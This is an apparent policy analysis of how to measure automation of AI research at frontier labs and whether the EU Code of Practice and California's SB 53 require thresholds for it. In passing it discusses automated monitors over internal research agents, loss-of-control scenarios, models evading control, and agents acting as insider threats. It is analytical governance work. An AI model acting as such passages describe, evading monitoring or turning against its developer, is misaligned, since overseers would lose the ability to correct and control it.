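The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put it at 75% or more of their new code. The code counted varies, even within one company. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers lines merged into its production code, while its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people, and Anthropic can't always trace who or what wrote a line.

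The volume of code is also a poor measure of productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't speed up the development of Anthropic's next model by four years.

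In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, using a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. In August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

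The index covers research as well as coding, which makes it a better measure of automation than lines of code. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directs the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that under Anthropic's definition of "leads", a human supervises, corrects and approves the output but doesn't have to understand it. The rise from 1% to 26% could therefore come partly from better models and partly from staff checking the output less closely. A regulator would want to know about both changes, but couldn't work out from either how much time Anthropic saved.

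OpenAI published its own figures in the same month, in a post called *Research Acceleration*. They cover staff productivity, the pace of experiments, and how often its coding agents succeeded or needed human help on tasks of different lengths. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This is a clearer milestone than a percentage, but OpenAI chose the definition and collected the data itself.

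### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is about 1.8, as in the earlier coding example. If *f* rises to 0.8, the speed-up is about 3.6.

The
share *f* is measured against the time that the whole project took before AI helped with it, so Anthropic's "80% of code" does not mean that *f* = 0.8. Suppose that writing code took 30% of that time, and the rest went on choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and working out what the results meant. If AI then wrote 80% of the code ten times as fast, it would speed up only 24% of the original work, and the whole project would go about 1.3 times as fast. Using *f* = 0.8 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's research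 had more than tripled in speed. For AI to double the pace at *s* = 10, it would have to speed up about 56% of the original work.

The same arithmetic shows that the total speed-up can't be calculated from the 26% figure alone. A generous assumption is that the index's percentages are shares of the time the work used to take. On that assumption, if the 26% that Claude leads goes ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the work as a whole goes about 1.3 times as fast. But people and AI collaborate on roughly another 64%. If that part also goes 1.2 times as fast, the total speed-up is about 1.5, and if it goes twice as fast, the total is about 2.2. Whether Anthropic has doubled its speed therefore depends mostly on how much AI speeds up tasks that people still direct closely, which the index doesn't measure.

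Limited computing power can reduce the gain further. Researchers who can write ten times as many experiments still have to run them on the same number of chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list computing power among the bottlenecks that could dampen acceleration, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible. In the formula, the time spent waiting for experiments belongs to the part that AI doesn't speed up. If experiments on a fixed stock of chips took half of the project's time, the project could go at most twice as fast. AI could raise this limit by picking better experiments or finding ways to run them with less computing power.

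With computing power fixed, the speed of AI progress might be proportional to researchers' output raised to some power below one. If the exponent is 0.5, quadrupling output would double the speed of progress, but if it is 0.3, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. These exponents are illustrations, but a modest disagreement about the true value would be enough to change whether a company is judged to have doubled its speed of progress.

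In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Asking staff and testing models

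Surveys are inexpensive and reach people who see the research firsthand, but small design choices can greatly affect the results. In February 2026 Anthropic based its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its AI R&D-4 threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR noted that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers therefore can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

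Five employees had initially given higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question (METR expected Anthropic to correct this). METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this view on its own tests and the model's months in public use. It also objected that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. If AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction, progress could speed up massively without AI replacing every researcher.

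Tests of the models are easier to repeat. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The results can be used to compare models on one task with a fixed goal and scoring, but *s* = 52 should not be put into the formula for research as a whole.

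METR's "time horizon" covers a wider range of tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. A longer horizon means a researcher can hand over longer tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks a company hands over or how long its staff spend checking the results.

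Existing tests also cover too narrow a range of tasks. METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Toner and colleagues think that a high degree of automation would probably require AI to reliably complete tasks of several months. A regulator couldn't currently test whether a system met a legal threshold of even three months. Toner and colleagues add that current tests greatly underrepresent "messy" tasks, those with vague goals, a lot of context or no clear measure of success, because such tasks are hard to specify and grade.

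Other benchmarks have similar defects. Chan and colleagues warn that test questions from public sources can leak into a model's training data, and that scores can vary with the software that testers build around a model. Scores can also get too close to the maximum to show further improvement. On SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, they rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years, so a statute that named the test at the start of that period would have needed amending by the end.

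### The pace of progress itself

The alternative is to measure how fast models improve instead of measuring the research process. This is closest to Anthropic's threshold. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of acceleration. Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up overall progress by much.

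In 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend. As of August, however, Epoch's independent data showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Both findings can be true, because one company can speed up while the field does not. Even so, a regulator deciding in August whether Anthropic had doubled its pace would have got different answers depending on whose data it used. METR's November finding of a roughly twofold speed-up relied on weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data.

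A jump in the index can have causes other than faster research. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. If so, the jump might be temporary, and later models would return to a slower trend. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its own index scores look better than Epoch's. Anthropic's June 2026 report on its research did not break down how much of the recent gain came from AI's help and how much from computing power, data and human-led research, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*.

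Measuring efficiency avoids part of this problem. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed score. If they need half as much as the year before, efficiency has doubled, however large the newest model is. But the comparison requires models trained with different amounts of computing power, and a company may have to train some of them specially. It also does not show whether people or AI found the improvements.

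A measure of the pace of research could also miss automation entirely. IFP considers it possible that fully automated research would only keep the current trend going. A company whose research followed that pattern would have no duties under a threshold based on acceleration.

### What a legal threshold needs

Lawmakers already use training compute as a measure, and it can be measured without a baseline. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and a developer that cuts it usually gets a weaker model. A threshold for automated AI research would need a definition that two inspectors would apply in the same way, a baseline to measure the speed-up against, data that outsiders can check, and a measure that is hard to game even for companies that know the legal consequences of the result.

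| Measure | Definition | Baseline | Checks by outsiders | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Clear once the law says which code counts | Not needed for a share | Need access to the company's code | Change who or what counts as the author |
| Share of work that AI leads | Depends on judgements about human direction | Needs a fixed list of tasks and weights | Need internal work records | Add nominal human steps |
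| Length of task completed | Clear for a given set of tasks | Times taken by skilled people | Possible for anyone with access to the model | Train for similar tasks, or hold back the model's best tools |
| Speed-up on a fixed engineering task | Very clear | The original code | Possible for anyone with access to the model | The same |
| Staff estimates | Vague | Staff must imagine working without AI | Possible if outsiders run the survey | Choose the wording and the respondents |
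| Pace of overall progress | Depends on the benchmarks | A past trend, or an estimate of progress without AI | Partly possible on released models | Choose favourable benchmarks or withhold a model |

The measures that outsiders can check most easily are the least direct indicators of acceleration. A regulator could write its own secret version of Anthropic's engineering task and run every new model on it, but the test would measure one skill, not the speed of a company's research. Measures of work and pace are more relevant, but they depend on internal records and considerable judgement.

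The hardest part of measuring the speed-up is probably estimating how fast research would go without AI. Developers have little reason to keep a team working without AI to find out. Chan and colleagues suggest experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on the same tasks. They rate these experiments as only moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive and results from different groups of people are hard to compare over time.

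Such an experiment could also become less reliable as researchers lose practice working without AI. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help ended up worse at understanding code and finding bugs. If researchers become slower without AI than they were in 2024, AI will appear to speed them up more than it does. A law could avoid this by comparing a company's current pace with its pace in a fixed past period, but that would also count gains from additional chips and staff.

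Companies could game the measure in either direction. At present a developer may want to look highly automated, and Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. If a high figure brought legal duties, the same company would have a reason to report a low one. For example, it could move work from "leads" to "collaborates" by requiring an employee to approve more of Claude's intermediate steps, even if nobody understood the work better as a result. Figures from before such a law would then be a poor guide to those reported after it.

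Outside checks help, but the terms of access matter. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, although it made no redactions and let METR disclose that a review was under way. METR said this was part of a pilot and that it wanted to limit Anthropic's future control to redactions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since said it will place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to what its employees have. They could check how Anthropic rates its tasks, but a regulator that relied on them would still want to know whether the company could dismiss them.

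### Several indicators or one number?

Any single measure can mislead, so some researchers want companies to disclose several. Chan and colleagues propose 14, including how researchers spend their time, which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. They argue that the measures matter in combination. If AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions while its work also shows more defects, that is reason to worry even if nobody can quantify the acceleration. Several unrelated figures are also harder to manipulate consistently than one.

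Anthropic's September figures show what this could look like. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked their actions and, across more than a billion decisions, blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. For assessing oversight, that last figure may be more informative than the 26%, because it gives an idea of how little of the work people see, though it can't show whether the monitors found the right cases.

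The share of computing power that goes to safety work is harder to interpret. In a sample week in July, safety work took around 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research. Within the portion used for AI-driven research, it took about 12%. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. A required minimum share could lead companies to run safety experiments that use more computing power, or to relabel existing experiments as safety work, without making anything safer.

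Disclosure also has drawbacks. Some figures would show competitors how a company works, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Totals could inform a debate in a legislature, but a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether one company had crossed a threshold. At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, some participants with government experience said that companies already shared information informally, and that strict legal requirements might lead companies' lawyers to restrict what the companies shared. A fixed list of indicators would also be difficult to update as people learned which ones mattered.

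A more basic objection is that disclosure alone triggers no safeguard. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Under a pure disclosure rule, a company could report that AI led 26% of its research, then 60%, then 95%, and comply each time. Legislators could react to these reports, but if research were speeding up as much as people fear, they might not have time to pass a law.

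Many researchers doubt that anyone can define a good threshold for this risk. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. The table above fits that description fairly well. IFP argues, however, that concrete thresholds might help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who expects research to hit a bottleneck can accept duties that begin only after a large acceleration, because they don't expect those duties ever to apply.

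How precise a threshold has to be depends on what it triggers. If crossing it forced a company to stop training models, a dispute over whether progress was 1.9 or 2.1 times the baseline could be worth billions of dollars, and no current measure could settle it. If crossing it only required the company to admit outside reviewers or file a fuller risk assessment, a false alarm would cost much less. A law could set several rough triggers, such as a large rise in the share of work that AI leads or in the length of tasks it completes, and require a review if any one was met. Existing measures are probably good enough for that, if someone outside the company can see the underlying records.

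A law could also test human oversight instead of speed. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and the people responsible for it would have to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work that depends on it would stop until they could. This test requires no baseline or estimate of acceleration, and a company couldn't pass it by adding nominal approvals. But it relies on the auditors' judgement, and researchers could understand every piece they were asked about while the company still moved too fast for anyone outside to respond.

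## How does the EU Code of Practice treat automated AI research?

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice has to consider whether its model's ability to automate AI research could lead to a serious risk, but it doesn't have to set a threshold for that ability. The first draft was stricter and counted automated AI research as a systemic risk in its own right, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Over the next eight months, the drafters moved it into the description of another risk, loss of control, and then into a list of that risk's possible causes.

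### How automated AI research stopped being a separate risk

The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that wrote the Code. They had to spell out duties in the AI Act, and the most relevant to automated AI research is the duty in Article 55 to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated use of models for AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Summaries by two law firms, DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI* and Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code*, both list AI research separately from loss of control. The drafters included AI research because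 they thought it could greatly increase the pace of AI development, with potentially unpredictable results. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a developer would have had to identify the dangerous capabilities behind each of the six risks and sort them into tiers of severity. AI research would therefore have had its own tiers.

On 12 December, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, objected to the item on AI research. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the item "is not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and that such research might at most contribute to other risks. The company also complained more broadly that the draft followed the priorities of a few large developers. It wanted more attention to the harm that immature AI products could do once they were in use everywhere. It also called loss of control speculative and not clearly defined, but the drafters kept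 that item.

A week later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) no longer had a separate risk for AI research. It gave research automation as an example under a risk now called "loss of human oversight", and added it to a list of capabilities for developers to consider when analysing risks. The drafters gave only a general explanation, writing that they had clarified that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This is close to Hugging Face's objection, but the drafters had received 354 survey responses to the first draft, and nothing shows that Hugging Face's in particular changed their minds.

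The explanation is also incomplete, because the principle that capabilities aren't risks is a good reason not to call a risk "automated AI research" but doesn't explain why the harm itself isn't listed. Skill at hacking is a capability too, and the drafters kept a risk for it by naming the harm it could do, large-scale cyberattacks. They could have done the same for AI research by naming a harm such as dangerous models arriving before anyone has safeguards for them.

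Practical considerations may have played a part. The second draft includes several that the drafters used to choose risks, such as whether a developer can meaningfully assess the risk and whether existing work shows how to do so. Acceleration is hard to measure, so it would have done poorly on both, though the drafters did not give this as a reason.

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) returned to the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer. They wrote that this risk "further includes" the ability to conduct autonomous AI research that could lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of new high-risk models without adequate mitigations. The draft's glossary said that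 "including" introduces the minimum a term covers, so signatories would have had little room to leave AI research out.

The final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), omits that wording. Its definition covers only cases in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists eight things from which this risk "may emerge", the last of which is "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

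The change narrows the risk considerably. Even if a research model does everything its developer asks, new models could emerge from its work unpredictably and without adequate safeguards. The third draft treated that as part of loss of control, but the final Code does so only if people might also lose control of a model in this sense. The drafters' reasons for this last change are unclear. The statement that the chairs and vice-chairs published with the final Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, doesn't mention AI research.

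### What the final Code requires

Although the Code is voluntary, ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code makes an important distinction between systemic risks and systemic risk sources, which are factors that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. Appendix 1.3 of the Code (Samwald et al.) lists these sources, starting with 14 model capabilities. The tenth item covers the abilities to self-replicate, self-improve and modify the environment in which the model runs. The eleventh is "capabilities to automate AI research and development". A model could have one without the other, for example if it were good at designing and training new models but had no means of changing itself.

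This list includes using tools and processing images and audio, which nearly every leading model can do, so a listed capability is not necessarily considered especially dangerous. The list also includes offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN capabilities and the ability to manipulate people, each of which has a matching entry in Appendix 1.4, the list of four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The ability to automate AI research has no entry of its own there and appears only among the possible causes of loss of control.

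Under Measure 2.1, signatories identify risks in two ways. They must include the four specified risks, and they must also look for others. For the second part, a signatory:

1. compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole;
2. analyses the relevant characteristics of those risks, such as their nature and their sources;
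3. decides on that basis which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

What follows depends on how the risk got onto the list.

| Step | Specified systemic risk | Additional systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | Every signatory must include it | Only if the signatory's own analysis finds it |
| Scenarios and analysis (Measure 2.2 and Commitment 3) | Always | Once the signatory has identified the risk |
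| Criteria for an acceptable risk (Measure 4.1) | Measurable tiers based on model capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | The same kind of tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far (Measure 1.1) | Always | Only if the signatory has set tiers |

The criteria matter because Measure 4.2 lets a signatory go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first act to make them acceptable, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

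A company whose framework included a tier for AI research would therefore have to describe the safeguards it would need at that tier. It would also have to give the AI Office an unredacted framework with its estimate of when a future model would reach the tier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing this kind of forecast in 2026.

### A model that does the research and accepts control

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model in the EU that can run most of an AI laboratory's research. The model proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results, while staff set the overall goals and approve the largest training runs. In every test, the model accepts correction and lets people shut it down, and nobody has caught it sabotaging anything. (The months when the company used the model only internally raise separate questions.) Does the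 company have to set a tier for AI research?

#### Through loss of control

The company has to assess loss of control because the Code lists it as a specified risk. It has to develop scenarios, test the model and set at least one measurable risk tier that the model has not reached. But it has a lot of freedom to decide what the scenarios and tiers cover.

Measure 2.2 calls for "appropriate" scenarios without prescribing any. A cautious company might describe its model designing a successor with a flaw that no one notices, and staff later finding they can't correct the successor. A less cautious company might consider only cases in which the current model escapes or resists. It could argue that loss of control "may" but need not emerge from creating other models, and that its own model doesn't create them "autonomously" as long as staff approve the training runs.

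The cautious company's reading, which includes successors, is the better one. The definition concerns control of "a model", which the glossary explains as any general-purpose model with systemic risk, so a successor would count. The company also has to identify the risks "stemming from" its current model, and a successor designed by that model is an obvious source of such risks. Samwald and colleagues add that signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

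Even so, the company doesn't have to set a tier for AI research just because it includes successors in a scenario, because Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each risk, not for each of its sources. The company could base its loss of control tiers on a model's ability to evade monitoring, or to copy itself and keep running without help. It could also set a tier that combines capabilities with propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), since the Code lets signatories consider both. If that tier covered only models that can automate research and also tend to resist correction, this well-behaved model would never reach it.

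The company must explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can question the explanation. The company must also include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including improvements in capability after the assessment. Such improvements are the expected result for a model whose main use is to improve AI, so the margin ought to be wide, but the Code doesn't specify a size.

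#### Through an additional systemic risk

The other route starts from the company's own list of possible risks. "Automated AI research" is a poor candidate on its own, for the reason Hugging Face gave, so the company would have to name a harm it could lead to. Tools for cyberattacks might improve faster than defenders can respond, which is a risk to public security. Or one company might pull so far ahead that governments and competitors can't check its power. The Code supports listing the second harm, because concentration of power is among the examples that signatories must draw on when compiling their lists.

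The company then analyses the nature of each risk. Several of the "contributing characteristics" in Appendix 1.2 fit automated AI research well. The risk grows with model capabilities, could outpace mitigations, could trigger other systemic risks and might be hard to reverse. But these characteristics only count in favour of treating a risk as systemic. The three essential characteristics come from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act.

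The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Automated AI research easily meets this condition, since only the most advanced models could run most of a laboratory's research.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. A company could argue that its research takes place in its own laboratory, perhaps in California, and affects Europe only through later products. But the definition includes impact due to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public security or society as a whole. Faster research will foreseeably bring dangerous models sooner, though experts disagree about how much sooner.

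Finally, the impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on a model to the people who use their products. The company passes on the models its research produces, along with any flaws they inherited, though it could argue that it does not pass on the speed of that research. In this example it also sells the research model itself, which customers could use to build their own models.

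In a paper introduced in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis asks whether developers will exploit ambiguities in this definition. He says the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" could cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far it affects the EU's internal market. His concern applies to automated AI research, because a company could admit that its model has high-impact capabilities and still argue that the impact of using them for research falls outside the definition.

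The company's best argument is that every successor will undergo its own assessment before release. If a later model is dangerously good at biology, it will reach a CBRN tier, and the company will have to deal with it then. This argument is persuasive for dangers that show up in one model at a time, but less so for dangers that come from the pace of development, because the company could find each new model acceptable while people had less and less time to check each one.

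If the company accepts that it has found an additional systemic risk, it can still avoid defining a tier for it. Measure 4.1 lets it use other acceptance criteria when tiers are "not suitable" for a risk that isn't one of the four. Tiers have to be measurable, so a company could point out that the acceleration of research is hard to measure and conclude in good faith that a tier won't work. It might instead promise that staff will review every major training run. That criterion could be sensible, but the company could keep meeting it no matter how much of the research its model took over.

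Some existing developer thresholds would also need rewording to serve as tiers, because the Code defines tiers by what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, wouldn't qualify on its own because it describes the company or the field rather than a model. Google's "automation level 1" depends on whether a model can replace a research team, so it is closer to what Measure 4.1 describes, provided that Google can measure it.

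### METR's example and the "state of the art"

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example of what a hypothetical developer could write to comply with the Code. It has four primary risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer also identifies any other systemic risks specific to its model's capabilities. METR kept this structure when it revised the example in November 2025.

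AI research is not one of the four categories, so a developer that adopted this outline would have to cover it under loss of control or add it separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give it its own category in their voluntary frameworks. METR's example shows how naturally a developer that starts from the Code's list ends up without a separate category for AI research, but it doesn't settle what the Code requires. In an earlier version, which drew mainly on the third draft, METR noted that the document did not represent its view of an ideal framework and had not been reviewed for legal compliance.

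Measure 1.1 of the Code, however, requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Three of the leading developers already have thresholds for AI research. The AI Office could argue that a framework without such a threshold is behind those of competitors and therefore not state of the art.

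This may be the strongest argument for requiring a tier, because it doesn't depend on how a company interprets loss of control or Article 3(65). The company would answer that Measure 4.1 already specifies which risks need tiers, and that a general standard of quality shouldn't add a fifth risk. It could also point to Meta and xAI, whose 2025 frameworks had no threshold for AI research. The argument also relies on what developers choose to do. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dropped their thresholds, the AI Office would find it harder to claim that the state of the art included one.

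The Code would at least make it difficult to drop a threshold quietly. A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog describing how and why it changed, and must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. It must also review the framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, if that change could foreseeably make a systemic risk unacceptable. Handing most research to AI is surely a material change, but the company could still deny that it makes any risk unacceptable.

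Some protection applies even without a tier for AI research. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats, which Samwald and colleagues define to include hostile operations by AI models with access to sensitive resources. A research agent that can read and change a laboratory's most valuable code is an insider in this sense, much as a human researcher would be. The company in the example therefore has to consider what would happen if its model acted against it, even though the model has shown no sign of this.

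### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can request documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

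The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. Departing from a measure in the Code doesn't in itself break the law, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. To fine the company in the example for having no tier for AI research, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources.

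How hard that would be depends on what the company had done. If it had never considered automated AI research, it would struggle to defend itself, because the Code lists the ability to automate research as a potential source of systemic risk. If it had considered the issue and recorded its reasons for deciding that its existing loss of control tiers were enough, the Commission would have to show that this judgement was inadequate. As written, the Code gives the Commission a firm basis for demanding that companies consider automated AI research, but a much weaker one for demanding that they set a threshold for it.

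However, the Commission doesn't have to limit its own investigation to the company's list of risks. It could evaluate a model's ability to automate research even if the company had set no tier for it. If it found serious cause for concern, it could ask for safeguards directly. This would be slower than setting a threshold in advance, and officials would need to know enough about the company's research to realise that they should investigate.

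The AI Office could also strengthen the requirement without rewriting the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. When they list possible risks, they must also take account of relevant information from the Office and from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. The Office could issue guidance that loss of control includes losing control of successor models, which would rule out the narrowest reading of Appendix 1.4. It could also say that tiers for loss of control should cover research automation, which would restore most of what the first draft contained.

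Amending the Code would take longer, and the drafters noted in the third draft that signatories would need to sign any update. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all written thresholds for AI research by the end of 2025, so a review could start from existing definitions, though none of these companies has solved the problem of measurement.

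The chairs and vice-chairs were less confident about the AI Office's capacity. They praised its staff but wrote that nobody there had the job of monitoring frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit to do this and an AI safety unit of 100 people. They also urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Automated AI research would clearly qualify, but an official who wanted to challenge a company's account of it would need to understand how the company's research worked, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

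## Do California, New York and Illinois hold developers to any AI research threshold?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois don't include the ability to automate AI research among their risks, though the EU Code lists it as something developers have to consider. All three state laws define a catastrophic risk through the same three kinds of model behaviour, none of which is speeding up research. They do require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that put an AI research threshold in its framework could face a fine for ignoring it. Anthropic, however, keeps its threshold in a voluntary policy, separate from the framework it wrote for California.

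### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Most of what SB 53 requires of large developers depends on the term "catastrophic risk". A framework, for example, consists of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a developer has no duty to write about a danger that falls outside the term. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute to" either of two levels of harm:

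- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

1. giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
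3. "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Even if it meets these conditions, a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model used with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage.

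### A model that doubles the pace of research

Suppose a company in California has a frontier model that doubles the pace of its AI research. Staff can correct the model and shut it down, and it has harmed nobody so far. Does using the model pose a catastrophic risk?

The definition covers foreseeable risk, so it can apply even though no one has been hurt yet. It can also apply whether or not the company has released the model, because "use" is on the list of covered activities. But it is difficult to find a listed behaviour that fits.

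Designing experiments and training runs is not assistance with a weapon. If the same model is also good at virology, the company has to assess it for that, but this is true of any model with that skill, whether or not it affects the pace of AI research.

The clause on cyberattacks and crimes comes a little closer. Research agents may work for hours with nobody watching, so a court might well find that they had no meaningful human supervision. But their conduct must also be a cyberattack or one of the four crimes, and writing training code is neither. An agent that broke into another company's servers to get data or computing power would meet this part of the definition, but the incident would count only if it could cause the required level of harm. Even then, the risk would come from the break-in, regardless of how fast the agent's research was.

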